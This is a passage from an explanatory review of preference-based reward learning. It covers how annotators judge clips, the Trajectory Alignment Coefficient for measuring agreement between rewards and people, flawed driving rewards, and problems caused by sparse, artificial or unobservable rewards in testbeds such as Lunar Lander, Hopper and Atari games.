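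Explaining the goal seems to be enough for agreement on the goal, but it doesn't settle how people will judge clips. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change this in a similar delivery game. All participants learned the reward first, and different groups then received different kinds of help:

- **Showing the numbers.** Some participants saw the summed reward of each clip, and others saw its regret. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their labels moved towards whichever one they saw. Rewards learned from these labels also led to near-perfect behaviour more often than rewards learned from a control group's labels, at almost every amount of data.
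- **Training.** Other participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised labelling with it. Their labels also moved in the intended direction. Training in regret led to better learned rewards, but training in summed reward led to comparatively poor ones.
- **Changing the question.** Rewording the question on the screen had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only in some settings.

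Showing people the numbers requires a known reward, so it is possible in a testbed but not in practice. Training has limits too. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in one game and had them label clips from another, the training in summed reward carried over but the training in regret did not. They suspect that people were too tired after learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game. The poor result after training in summed reward also shows that labels can fit the learner's assumptions better and still produce a worse reward.

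Annotators may also depart from their instructions on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm. An annotator who punishes deaths in Montezuma's Revenge may be doing something similar.

A more principled objection is that a good method should be able to learn any reward, including an odd one. Freire and colleagues note that users have complex and varied preferences a designer can't fully anticipate. A method that works only for rewards most people find natural may fail the users who most need it. On this view, a testbed with a strange reward and simulated labels is better than a popular game, because it shows whether the method depends on assumptions about what people usually want.

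This is a good argument for including odd rewards, but a test with an odd reward covers only causes 1 and 2. It can't detect problems that come from the annotators, such as giving credit for progress or disliking deaths. People are likely to bring these habits to many tasks, and a method for learning from people has to cope with them. An odd reward is also hard to use with human labels if people can't tell from a video which clip is better.

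The remaining objection is that a natural reward may be too easy to guess. If most people would want a robot arm to close an open drawer, a model with enough general knowledge may predict this before it receives any labels. A high score would then overstate how much it learned from feedback.

Work with vision-language models, which take in both images and text, makes this plausible. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), such a model provides all the preference labels. It receives a short description of the goal and two images of the agent's behaviour. It writes a comparison of how well each image achieves the goal, then turns that comparison into a label. The software discards pairs on which the model gives no preference. For a new task, a researcher has to supply only the goal description.

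*RL-VLM-F* supports the objection only by inference, because it aims to save human labour and doesn't test whether a model can guess the goal without being told. It does suggest that a model given a one-sentence description of the goal can use general knowledge to fill in much of what people would otherwise teach through hundreds of comparisons.

*Preference VLM* (2025), however, reports that labels from a vision-language model were too noisy without further training, and that adapting the model required some human feedback. With that feedback, the method needed up to 50% fewer human labels for comparable or better results. An adapted model also carried over to similar tasks, where it cut the need for new human labels by a further 75%. Prior knowledge therefore replaced some, but not all, of the human feedback in these experiments, and newer models can probably replace more.

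Researchers can check for guessing by reversing the labels. If the labels favour opening the drawer and the arm still closes it, the system is relying on what it already expected. A goal that is unusual but easy to explain, such as staying level with the other cars in Enduro, serves the same purpose. Christiano and colleagues' guide for that task told annotators to mark down both passing and being passed. The researchers judged the result from videos. A program could instead deduct a point each time either happened, and people could apply that reward after reading one sentence.

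## How can agreement between a reward function and people be measured?

Researchers can check a known reward against people's judgements before they train any agent. They collect examples of behaviour, ask people which examples are better, add up the reward for each one, and compare the two rankings. The simplest version needs only two examples.

### A crash or a parked car

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, closely examined ten published reward functions for training self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, and presumed that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. They set one reward function aside because a collision seemed impossible in its task. Seven of the other nine gave the car that crashed a higher return than the parked car.

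These returns can be worked out on paper. The reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA, for example, has five parts:

- 1 point for each metre of progress
- 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained
- a deduction of 0.00002 points for total collision damage
- a deduction of 2 points for moving fully onto the sidewalk
- a deduction of 2 points for moving fully into the other lane

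Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h, and a crash that wrecks the car after it swerves into the other lane. The car gets 500 points for progress and 3 for speed. It loses 2 points for entering the other lane and almost nothing for the damage, a penalty equal to the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Its return is 501, while a parked car's is 0.

The calculation depends on assumptions, but this result is not sensitive to them. The 3 points for speed already outweigh the penalties, so the crash would score higher on a route of any length. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which most of the published agents used in training. Discounting would make this reward look worse, because the crash comes at the end of the trip, so its penalty would shrink the most.

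A reward function that fails the test has a real flaw, but an agent trained on it won't necessarily crash. A completed trip earns 1,003 points under the same function, so an agent that can drive safely should still do so. The flaw matters for agents that can't drive safely, because a car that crashes halfway on every trip outscores one that never moves. A testbed has to rank imperfect agents like these. One of the seven functions came from a racing game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply.

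Passing the test proves little. For the two functions that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how reliable a car must be before driving is better than staying parked. One function was for crossing an intersection. It gives about 0.8 for a completed crossing, −1 for staying parked until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. If the car succeeds with probability p, driving and parking are equally good when

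0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 0.83. The function therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. The stricter of the two functions tolerates a crash about every kilometre. That is 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

A large crash penalty can teach an untrained agent never to move, so a designer might prefer a small one. That reason applies only to training, not to scoring a finished agent. Even for training, Knox and colleagues say that designers can instead start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves.

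### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

One pair can show that a reward and a person disagree, but not how often. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. They base it on Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945 for comparing two rankings. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the researchers compute which trajectory in each pair has the higher return, and they count four kinds of pair:

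- **P**: the person and the reward rank the pair in the same order.
- **Q**: they rank it in opposite orders.
- **X0**: the two returns are equal, but the person has a preference.
- **Y0**: the person calls the pair equal, but the returns differ.

The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X0)(P + Q + Y0)).

The measure is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Pairs that are tied in both rankings don't count. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the measure, because only the order of the returns matters.

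Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with four driving options: a safe trip (return 10), staying parked (0), a crash (−50), and a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash. The gamble's average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

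A simpler measure, the percentage of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, goes wrong when there are ties. Suppose a person has a strict preference in each of ten pairs. A sparse reward orders three of them correctly and ties the other seven, because neither trajectory in those pairs reaches the goal. A dense reward orders eight correctly and two incorrectly.

| | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
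| --- | --- | --- |
| Same order (P) | 3 | 8 |
| Opposite order (Q) | 0 | 2 |
| Tied by the reward only (X0) | 7 | 0 |
| Tied by the person only (Y0) | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement, counting ties as failures | 30% | 80% |
| Agreement, leaving ties out | 100% | 80% |
| Coefficient | 3 / √(10 × 3) = 0.55 | 6 / √(10 × 10) = 0.60 |

For the sparse reward, (P − Q) divided by all the pairs, including ties, is 0.3, while (P − Q) divided by only the untied pairs is 1. For the dense reward, both ratios are 0.6. When the person has no ties, the coefficient is the geometric mean of the two ratios, which makes it a compromise between counting ties against a reward and leaving them out.

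The two rewards have similar coefficients but would produce very different labels. A simulated annotator would give three correct labels and seven ties using the sparse reward, and eight correct labels and two wrong ones using the dense reward. Researchers should therefore report the four counts as well as the coefficient. They also need the counts when a reward ties every pair, since the formula then divides zero by zero.

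Ten pairs are also too few to estimate the coefficient precisely. If a reward function orders 8 of 10 independent pairs correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs roughly from 0 to 0.9. With 80 correct out of 100, it runs from about 0.4 to 0.7. Pairs that share a trajectory aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

### Does a higher coefficient mean a better reward?

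Muslimani and colleagues designed the coefficient to help people write reward functions, and tested it for that purpose in both of their studies with practitioners. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficients came from the task's own performance measure, so the study didn't test agreement with a person.

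In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human preferences and a harder task. Another 11 practitioners set the eight weights in the reward function of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the researcher wanted. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to the clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

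The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward function. On average, the agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The individual results show how fragile this comparison is:

- **With the coefficient:** 100%, 100%, 99%, 60%, 17% and 0%
- **Without it:** 99%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0%

The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The study is encouraging evidence that the coefficient helps designers, but one or two different participants could have changed the result.

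The same study gives reasons not to use the coefficient to predict how well agents will learn. Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models on the 148 labels, some with the usual cross-entropy loss and others by maximising a smooth approximation of the coefficient.

| Reward function | Coefficient | Landings on the pad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The game's default reward | 0.62 | 100% |
| Ten rewards learned with cross-entropy | 0.80 to 0.85 | 50% on average |
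| Ten rewards learned by maximising the approximate coefficient | 0.81 to 0.88 | 70% on average |

The default reward produced the best agents despite having the lowest coefficient. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because the learned rewards were fitted to the labels used to compute the coefficients. But the coefficient also measures something other than how well a reward trains agents. Many of the pairs showed two failures, and the researcher preferred a quick crash to one that came after long, wasteful hovering. A reward can rank such failures differently from the researcher and still teach an agent to land, and a reward that ranks the clips well can be hard to learn from.

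### Vetting a testbed

A testbed's reward already exists, so the coefficient can help researchers decide whether to use it. They could proceed as follows:

1. Collect complete runs of varied quality, all from the same starting position.
2. Explain the goal to several people, without showing them the reward function, and have them compare pairs of runs.
3. Compute the coefficient and watch the pairs on which the people and the reward disagree.
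4. Repeat the comparison with clips of the length that annotators will see in the experiment.

The coefficient for complete runs matters for scoring agents, and the one for clips matters for replacing human labels with simulated ones. Lunar Lander's default reward illustrates why the third step matters. If it disagrees with people mostly about how to crash, it can still separate good agents from bad ones, although it may rank two bad agents in the wrong order.

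The distance between two known reward functions measures agreement with people only if one of the functions already represents what people want.

### Why the same goal can give different rankings of clips

Complete runs and clips need separate coefficients because two reward functions can have the same best policy and still rank clips differently, as can happen when one is a shaped version of the other.

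Potential-based shaping adds the change in a potential to the reward at every step. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number. With a discount factor γ, moving from situation s to situation s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition never changes which policy is best.

Now take a clip that passes through the situations s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and leave out discounting, so that γ = 1. If the clip's original return is R, its shaped return is

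R + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = R + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the end and the start are left.

Designers set the potential to 0 at the end of a complete run. Shaping then changes the return of every run from the same starting position by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove a similar result for discounted rewards in tasks that never end. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the behaviours being compared have the same distribution of starting positions. It can change the ranking of clips, because they stop partway through a run, at points with different potentials.

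Suppose a robot gets 1 point for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, and the potential is minus its distance from the goal in steps. In two clips, the robot starts 6 steps from the goal. It ends 3 steps away in clip A and 8 steps away in clip B.

| | Original return | Change in potential | Shaped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip A (6 steps away to 3) | 0 | −3 − (−6) = 3 | 3 |
| Clip B (6 steps away to 8) | 0 | −8 − (−6) = −2 | −2 |

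The original reward scores the clips equally, while the shaped reward scores A much higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this raises the probability of preferring A from 50% to over 99%, even though the goal is the same. For complete runs that start 6 steps away, shaping raises the total reward from 1 to 7 for success and from 0 to 6 for failure, so success still earns 1 more.

Most people would probably choose clip A too. If the potential is the highest return still available, the shaped return equals the negative of the regret that predicted people's choices in the delivery-van experiment. So when a reward has a high coefficient for complete runs and a low one for clips, people are probably giving credit for progress rather than wanting something else.

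Lunar Lander's default reward already contains terms of this type. Four of its eight terms depend on changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and the number of legs touching the ground. Over a clip, each of these terms adds up to the net change in its quantity from start to end, multiplied by a weight. A version of the game without these four terms would produce quite different labels for clips.

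### Choosing the pairs

The coefficient depends on which pairs people compare. Suppose there are no ties, and a reward agrees with people on 95% of easy pairs, such as an expert against a beginner, and on 60% of close ones. If 80% of the pairs are easy, overall agreement is 88% and the coefficient is 0.76. If only 20% are easy, agreement is 67% and the coefficient is 0.34. Both coefficients are correct, but a researcher comparing two fairly good agents needs the second.

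The sample must also include behaviour that might expose a disagreement. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of trajectories, for example from partly trained agents that learned from different reward functions. This variety seems especially important for a testbed, because agents trained only on the known reward tend to do what it rewards, whereas an agent with a badly learned reward may do something they never did. The sample should therefore include odd behaviour, such as standing still or going in circles, even if agents trained on the known reward rarely do it.

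The evidence on sample size is mixed. In the grid world, Muslimani and colleagues calculated coefficients for 54 reward functions from small sets of trajectories and compared them with coefficients from 1,200 trajectories. The average correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. However, a full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs, and these rankings came from an error-free performance measure.

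*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) gave the coefficient a more demanding test in a racing simulator, using it to screen new reward functions before training. It then used a set of 400 preferences to test how well coefficients from smaller samples predicted preferences between the trained agents. The coefficients were reliable only above a certain sample size. The main experiments collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the screening probably didn't help much there. A few dozen comparisons may be enough in a simple grid world, but they are too few to rely on in a complex environment.

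### How long should the clips be?

People need to see enough behaviour to judge it. If annotators are guessing because a clip is too short, the coefficient will be low however good the reward is. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate clips of simulated robots, including Hopper. They found 50-step clips too short to judge Hopper, so they used clips of up to 200 steps. They avoided much longer clips because spreading a single judgement over more steps makes reward learning harder.

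Clips of varying length cause another problem. Some of the Hopper clips were shorter than 200 steps because the robot had fallen, and the longer ones typically showed better behaviour. Hopper's reward also gives 1 point for every step without a fall. People and the reward could therefore agree on many pairs because both rank the longer clip higher. To find out whether they also agree about how well the robot hops, researchers would have to compare clips of equal length.

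### When annotators disagree

People don't always agree with one another, which limits how well any reward can agree with them. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants chose their own rating scales, which had between 4 and 12 levels. Two people can use different scales and still rank the clips in the same order. But participants also often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, so they were judging something the return didn't capture, or judging inconsistently.

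Disagreement between annotators limits how closely a reward can agree with them on average. Suppose two annotators have no ties and agree on 80% of pairs. A reward can match both of them on those pairs but only one of them on the other 20%. Its average agreement with the two is therefore at most 80% + 10% = 90%, which corresponds to an average coefficient of 0.8. With more annotators, the highest possible average agreement is the share of people who side with the majority, averaged across pairs.

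This ceiling is higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, which is 80%, or a coefficient of 0.6. A known reward with an average coefficient of 0.7 would therefore agree with the two annotators more than they agree with each other. But 0.7 would be a poor result if the annotators agreed on nearly every pair.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling by having several people label the same pairs. If some people label the pairs twice, researchers can also tell how much of the disagreement is inconsistency and how much is a real difference of opinion. The Lunar Lander labels came from one person, so it is unknown how close the default reward's coefficient of 0.62 is to the ceiling, or whether another person's labels would have produced a very different coefficient.

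### Whose preferences count?

More labels will average out careless mistakes but not real differences in what people want. Knox and colleagues list many groups with an interest in how a self-driving car behaves, including passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents. The weight each group deserves may depend on the place and the vehicle. Almost all of these groups would agree about the crash and the parked car, which is why that test works without a survey. They may disagree about how hard the car should brake or how much room it should leave a cyclist.

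In Muslimani and colleagues' work on Gran Turismo 7, experts ranked races from most aggressive to most timid. The researchers used preferences based on this order to teach aggressive driving and the reverse preferences to teach timid driving. Reversing every preference swaps P and Q, so a reward with a coefficient of 0.7 for one style has −0.7 for the other. Pooling the two sets of preferences would give every reward a coefficient of 0, which would look like the result of random labelling.

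A testbed avoids part of this problem because researchers can tell annotators the goal. In the Hopper study, for instance, participants read that falling immediately is worst and that several hops in a row are best. The coefficient then measures agreement with people who have read those instructions, so researchers should use the same instructions and similar people when they collect training labels. A reward that matches its designer's preferences may not match those of contractors who see the task for the first time. If groups of annotators want different things, a separate coefficient for each group will show whose preferences the testbed's score represents.

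## What goes wrong when the reward is sparse or artificial?

A reward function can pick out the same best runs as people do and still produce labels that teach a reward model very little. This happens when the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero at nearly every step, because most pairs of clips then have equal returns. Other reward functions are artificial, meaning that designers added terms to help with training or scoring rather than to describe the goal. These produce plenty of labels, but the labels depend partly on things that no viewer would notice or care about, such as a penalty for effort that isn't visible in a video.

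### Most pairs are ties

Suppose a game gives a fixed reward for one rare event, such as picking up a key, and a randomly chosen clip contains that event with probability p. Two clips have different returns only if exactly one of them contains the event. Either clip could be the one that does, so the share of pairs with different returns is 2p(1 − p).

| Clips that contain the event | Pairs with a winner | Out of 6,800 labels |
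| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 3,400 |
| 10% | 18% | 1,224 |
| 1% | 2% | 135 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 14 |

The values of p are illustrative, but 6,800 labels was the full budget in the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. At p = 1%, an annotator has to look at about 50 pairs to find one with a winner.

Longer clips produce fewer ties. If the event happens once every 2,500 steps on average, a 25-step clip contains it about 1% of the time and a 100-step clip about 4% of the time, which raises the share of pairs with a winner from 2% to 7.5%. But annotators take longer to watch each pair, and the reward model has to infer which of 100 steps led to the preference. Christiano and colleagues say that ties never made up a large majority of their data, and they attribute this to comparing clips instead of single moments.

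### What happens to a tied pair

Researchers can mark a tied pair as equal, throw it away, or let the simulated annotator pick a winner anyway.

Marking a tied pair as equal is the most faithful option. An equal label pushes the two predicted returns together, so the reward model learns that neither clip is worth more than the other. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they weren't too common. When ties are very common, they account for nearly all of the loss. A reward model that gives every step the same reward has a loss of 0.693 on every pair. That is also the lowest possible loss on a tie, so if 98% of pairs are ties, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.679, which is only 2% lower.

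This also makes the loss a poor measure of whether the model has learned anything. Ibarz and colleagues report that the loss stayed fairly close to its lowest possible value in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, their games with sparse rewards. With enough ties, the loss would stay close to that value even if the model had learned nothing.

Throwing ties away removes this problem but shrinks the dataset. In the example, 135 pairs remain, and the model gets no direct evidence that ordinary situations are equally unrewarding. The experimental results on skipping conflict:

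- Lee and colleagues tested simulated annotators on a four-legged walking robot with a dense reward. Skipping pairs in which both clips had low returns worked better than labelling every pair exactly. So did marking near-ties as equal.
- Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used a similar skipping rule on simulated robots. Their reward models predicted unseen labels at least as well as models trained on exact labels, but the resulting agents did far worse.

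One difference is that Lee and colleagues collected new labels as the agent improved, while Tien and colleagues collected all theirs beforehand. Skipping pairs of bad clips may be harmless if the agent's later mistakes will be labelled too. Without new labels, the model may never learn to tell one kind of bad behaviour from another.

The worst option is to pick a winner when two clips have equal returns, and a simulated annotator can do this by accident. Lee and colleagues define their ideal annotator as preferring the first clip if it has the higher return and the second clip "otherwise", so an exact tie counts as a win for the second clip. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) defines a preference only for unequal returns, which leaves whoever writes the code to choose the label for a tie.

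If the clips are in random order, an "otherwise" rule labels ties at random. The effect averages out over many labels, but rare situations get few. Suppose that in 20 tied pairs, one clip shows a certain room and the other doesn't. About one time in nine, one side will get at least 14 of the 20 labels. The best fit to a 14–6 split is a return difference of ln(14/6), or about 0.85, even though the room is worth nothing. If the order isn't random, the bias can be systematic. For example, if older clips always come first, the rule favours newer behaviour.

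A tie threshold should prevent this, but the usual formula fails on sparse rewards. *RIME* (2024), which follows Lee and colleagues here, marks a pair as equal if the difference in return is less than

0.1 × (clip length / episode length) × the agent's average return.

With 50-step clips, 1,000-step episodes and an average return of 600, the rule marks two clips as equal if their rewards differ by less than 3 points. For an agent that has never earned a reward, this threshold is 0. A difference of 0 is not less than 0, so the rule doesn't mark exact ties as equal, even though almost every pair is tied at that stage. Researchers who use a sparse reward should check for exact ties separately and report how many there were.

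### Sparse rewards in two Atari games

Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye produced a high proportion of equal labels, and Ibarz and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards make preference learning harder. Their agents made no progress in either game with preference labels alone.

Demonstrations helped by giving the agent behaviour to imitate and by letting the software create extra preference labels. It paired each clip from the agent's early behaviour with a random clip from the expert and marked the expert's as better. With the full budget, this added 1,000 labels, none of them ties. The extra labels improved scores in both games. In Private Eye, an agent trained with preference labels but without these extra ones did much worse than one that only imitated the expert. With the extra labels, it averaged 52,000 points, compared with 42,500 for an agent trained on the demonstrations and the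 true reward.

A shortage of informative labels may also explain why labelling mistakes did so much harm in Montezuma's Revenge. In the example where 135 pairs have a winner, the other 6,665 are ties. If an annotator wrongly picks a winner in 5% of those ties, that adds about 333 false preferences, more than twice the number of real ones. The same error rate does much less harm in a game where half the pairs have a winner.

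### Ties and exploration are different problems

Sparse rewards cause two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is that clips tie, which limits what an annotator can say about them. Better labels fix this, but they don't fix the second problem, which is that the agent explores too poorly to ever produce a clip worth preferring.

Freire and colleagues isolate exploration in a task called Branching. The agent makes ten choices in a row, each with two options. A single wrong choice leads to a dead end with no reward, so only one of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences earns a reward. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in 1,024 episodes. Even if annotators compared complete episodes from this agent, only 0.2% of pairs would differ in reward.

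Preference learning did worse on Branching than methods that learn from expert demonstrations, which show the agent the right sequence. Freire and colleagues point out that a preference learner has to find the goal several times before the reward model changes much. They add that the learner can get stuck, because the reward model gives a more or less random value to a rewarding situation the first time the agent reaches it. If that value is low, training steers the agent away, and annotators never see the clips that would correct the mistake.

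They tried three remedies, and all of them raised scores on Branching:

- training the agent more slowly, so that its behaviour stayed varied for longer (a modest gain)
- making 10% of its actions random when collecting clips for comparison
- adding a bonus for situations that had rarely appeared in comparisons

None of these changes how the annotator labels a pair, so the gains came from better clips. But with the bonus, the agent did poorly on two tasks with many possible situations, probably because it explored too much.

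Researchers can separate the two problems in their own testbeds by starting from recorded behaviour that already includes successes. If the method still fails, exploration isn't the cause. They can also count how many episodes contain any reward.

### Progress that people can see

A person may clearly prefer one clip over another even when neither contains any reward. In Enduro, annotators gave credit for catching up with other cars, and participants in the delivery-van experiment cared about where each clip ended.

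For this reason, *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) replaces summed reward with regret, the gap between what the best policy could have earned and what the agent's own policy earns. The paper plots 5,000 samples from a simulated robot arm that has to pick an object out of a bin. Most of the reward came when the arm completed the task, while regret was spread much more evenly over the steps. Regret therefore distinguishes between early clips that summed reward would treat as nearly equal. The task comes from Meta-world, a collection of robot-arm tasks that researchers often use for its dense rewards, but even a reward that is rarely zero can be sparse in practice if nearly all of the return comes at the end.

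The method also requires knowing which policy produced each clip. A poor outcome can come from a bad policy or from bad luck, and the clip alone may not show which. Software can easily record which policy was used, but a person watching two videos can't tell.

It is less clear that human labels solve the problem. Kim and colleagues compared human and simulated labels for a four-legged robot in a maze, where the standard reward comes only at the goal. The agents learned from recorded behaviour, so they didn't have to explore. The table gives average scores over eight runs for Kim and colleagues' own method.

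| Recorded data | True reward | Simulated labels | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium maze, "play" | 74 | 66 | 70 |
| Medium maze, "diverse" | 68 | 68 | 65 |
| Large maze, "play" | 49 | 23 | 42 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 44 | 45 | 20 |

Human labels were much better on one large-maze dataset and much worse on the other, but the averages over all four datasets were almost the same. Seeing which way the robot is heading evidently isn't always enough, because the right path through a maze may lead away from the goal for a while.

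Live ratings are another way to get information about progress. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recorded ratings from 50 people, who each watched agents learn three visual tasks for five or ten minutes per task and rated them continuously from −1 to 1. The agents had trained on these ratings plus a sparse reward at the end of each episode. Ji and Chen turned the ratings into preferences by comparing moments within the same five seconds, so that ten consecutive ratings give 45 pairs, and treated small differences as ties. They then combined different people's reward models by a kind of vote. In the more complex tasks, agents that continued training with the combined model outperformed agents trained on a dense reward written by experts.

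This is good evidence that people can supply what a sparse reward leaves out. But the agents also received the sparse reward while people were rating them, so it doesn't test whether they could learn the goal from feedback alone. Ji and Chen compared only nearby moments because people's standards, unlike a sparse reward, changed over time. A rater might praise an agent for looking around early on and mark it down for the same behaviour later.

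A reward model can also make a sparse reward denser by accident. Because a label covers a whole clip, the model tends to assign some reward to the steps that lead up to the rewarded event. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is why their robotics agents did slightly better with 1,400 simulated labels than with the true reward. But Ibarz and colleagues warn that agents can exploit badly timed rewards. For example, an agent may learn to approach a key repeatedly without ever picking it up.

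### Rewards for things that annotators don't see

Hopper gives a bonus for every step without a fall, which can teach an agent to survive even without feedback. In the standard version, a fall ends the episode, so two clips of equal length contain almost the same number of bonus points, and the bonus largely cancels out when the clips are compared. The labels therefore carry almost no information about falling, although the bonus is a large part of a good score.

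If the episode continues after a fall, the bonus can instead dominate the labels. A robot that stands still for 50 steps gets 50 points, while one that hops at 2 metres per second gets 3 points per step, or 45 points if it falls after 15 steps. The simulated annotator therefore prefers the robot that stood still. Many people would too, but some would prefer the one that was learning to hop. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings from their robotics tasks and added a penalty for leaving the healthy range, so the agent had to learn from the labels that falling is bad.

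Effort penalties cause a different mismatch. When two clips look identical, a simulated annotator can still prefer the one in which the robot used slightly less force. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing the torque penalty. Keeping the penalty makes simulated labels more informative than human ones could be, and makes the final score depend on something human annotators had no way to teach. The effect depends on the size of the penalty. Hopper's is so small that it hardly affects the ranking of agents, though it can still decide close comparisons between clips.

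### Rewards with many terms

The eight terms in Lunar Lander's reward have very different scales. Most of the sizes below come from the official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page. The three weights of 100 on distance, speed and tilt come from the formula that Tien and colleagues give.

| Term | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Getting closer to the pad | 100 per unit of distance |
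| Slowing down | 100 per unit of speed |
| Straightening up | 100 per radian |
| Legs touching the ground | 10 per leg |
| Firing the main engine | −0.3 per frame |
| Firing a side engine | −0.03 per frame |
| Crashing | −100 |
| Landing safely | 100 |

Straightening up by about six degrees is worth 10 points, the same as touching the ground with a leg or leaving the main engine off for 33 frames. Few people who watched the game would come up with these relative values.

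An exact simulated annotator always marks the clip with the higher reward as better, whether the clips differ by 100 points for a crash or by 0.03 points for firing a side engine for one frame. An annotator that follows the Bradley–Terry model is more realistic here, since it would almost always prefer the better clip in the first case but only about 51% of the time in the second.

Even the official description of a reward may not be precise enough. The page describes the 100 points for crashing or landing as an additional reward, but a development version of the Farama Foundation's documentation says the crash penalty replaces the last step's reward. The difference is probably small, but anyone reproducing a result needs the exact version of the code.

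### Differences that are too small, and sizes that disappear

Unlike in Montezuma's Revenge, exact ties are uncommon in Enduro, so nearly every pair has a winner, even when nobody could see the difference. This explains why Ibarz and colleagues' reward model had such a high loss there although the agent drove well. The lowest possible loss is small when there are few ties, and failing to predict many one-point differences is enough to raise the loss to several times that minimum. Counting differences of a few points as ties would make the labels more like a person's and the loss easier to interpret.

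Comparisons also don't record how large a difference in reward is. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, comparing a reward of 10 with one of 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. If a game has rewards of 10, 11 and 100, labels on single events reveal only their order, and a reward model could fit those labels just as well with values of 1, 2 and 3.

The learned values can lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose the agent can earn 10 points every 5 steps or 100 points every 30 steps. The second option is better, at 3.3 points per step against 2. But if the learned values of these rewards are 1 and 3, the first option looks better, at 0.2 per step against 0.1. The agent in Seaquest had a similar difficulty with divers and enemies.

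The model can learn the relative sizes of rewards from comparisons between different numbers of large and small events. If a clip with one 100-point event beats a clip with nine 10-point events, the larger event must be worth more than nine of the smaller ones. Such clips are rare when rewards are sparse. Random errors in the labels can also reveal sizes, as in the gamble example, but only over a narrow range. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeler picks the better clip 73% of the time when the clips differ by 1 point, but more than 99.99% of the time whether they differ by 10 points or 90.

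Comparisons don't record how much better one clip is than another, which has an advantage too. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model to each clip's true return instead of to comparisons, the results on the robotics tasks were much worse, probably because the returns varied so much in scale.

### Can the learner observe what the reward depends on?

A reward model can't learn a reward that depends on information it never receives. An environment with such a reward can still work well for ordinary reinforcement learning.

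Tien and colleagues trained a simulated robot to feed a person with a spoon. The true reward depends partly on how much food reaches the mouth and how much falls on the floor. When the reward model could observe the food, the trained robot succeeded 97% of the time. When it couldn't, the robot succeeded 4% of the time, bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, because it could learn which movements caused spills from the reward it received during training.

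Rewards that depend on change are easy to overlook. Lunar Lander rewards the agent for getting closer to the pad, so its reward depends on the previous step as well as the current one. According to the documentation for their code, Tien and colleagues added features to the standard observations so that the true reward could be inferred from the inputs. But the inputs their paper lists for Lunar Lander are all current values. Velocity roughly indicates how the position is changing, but some information may still be missing. The learned reward predicted 94% of unseen labels correctly, yet the agent trained on it had an average return of −747, compared with 179 for an agent trained on the true reward.

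Giving the reward model enough information isn't sufficient either. Tien and colleagues also trained reward models on 52,326 simulated labels with every relevant feature included.

| Task | Unseen labels predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
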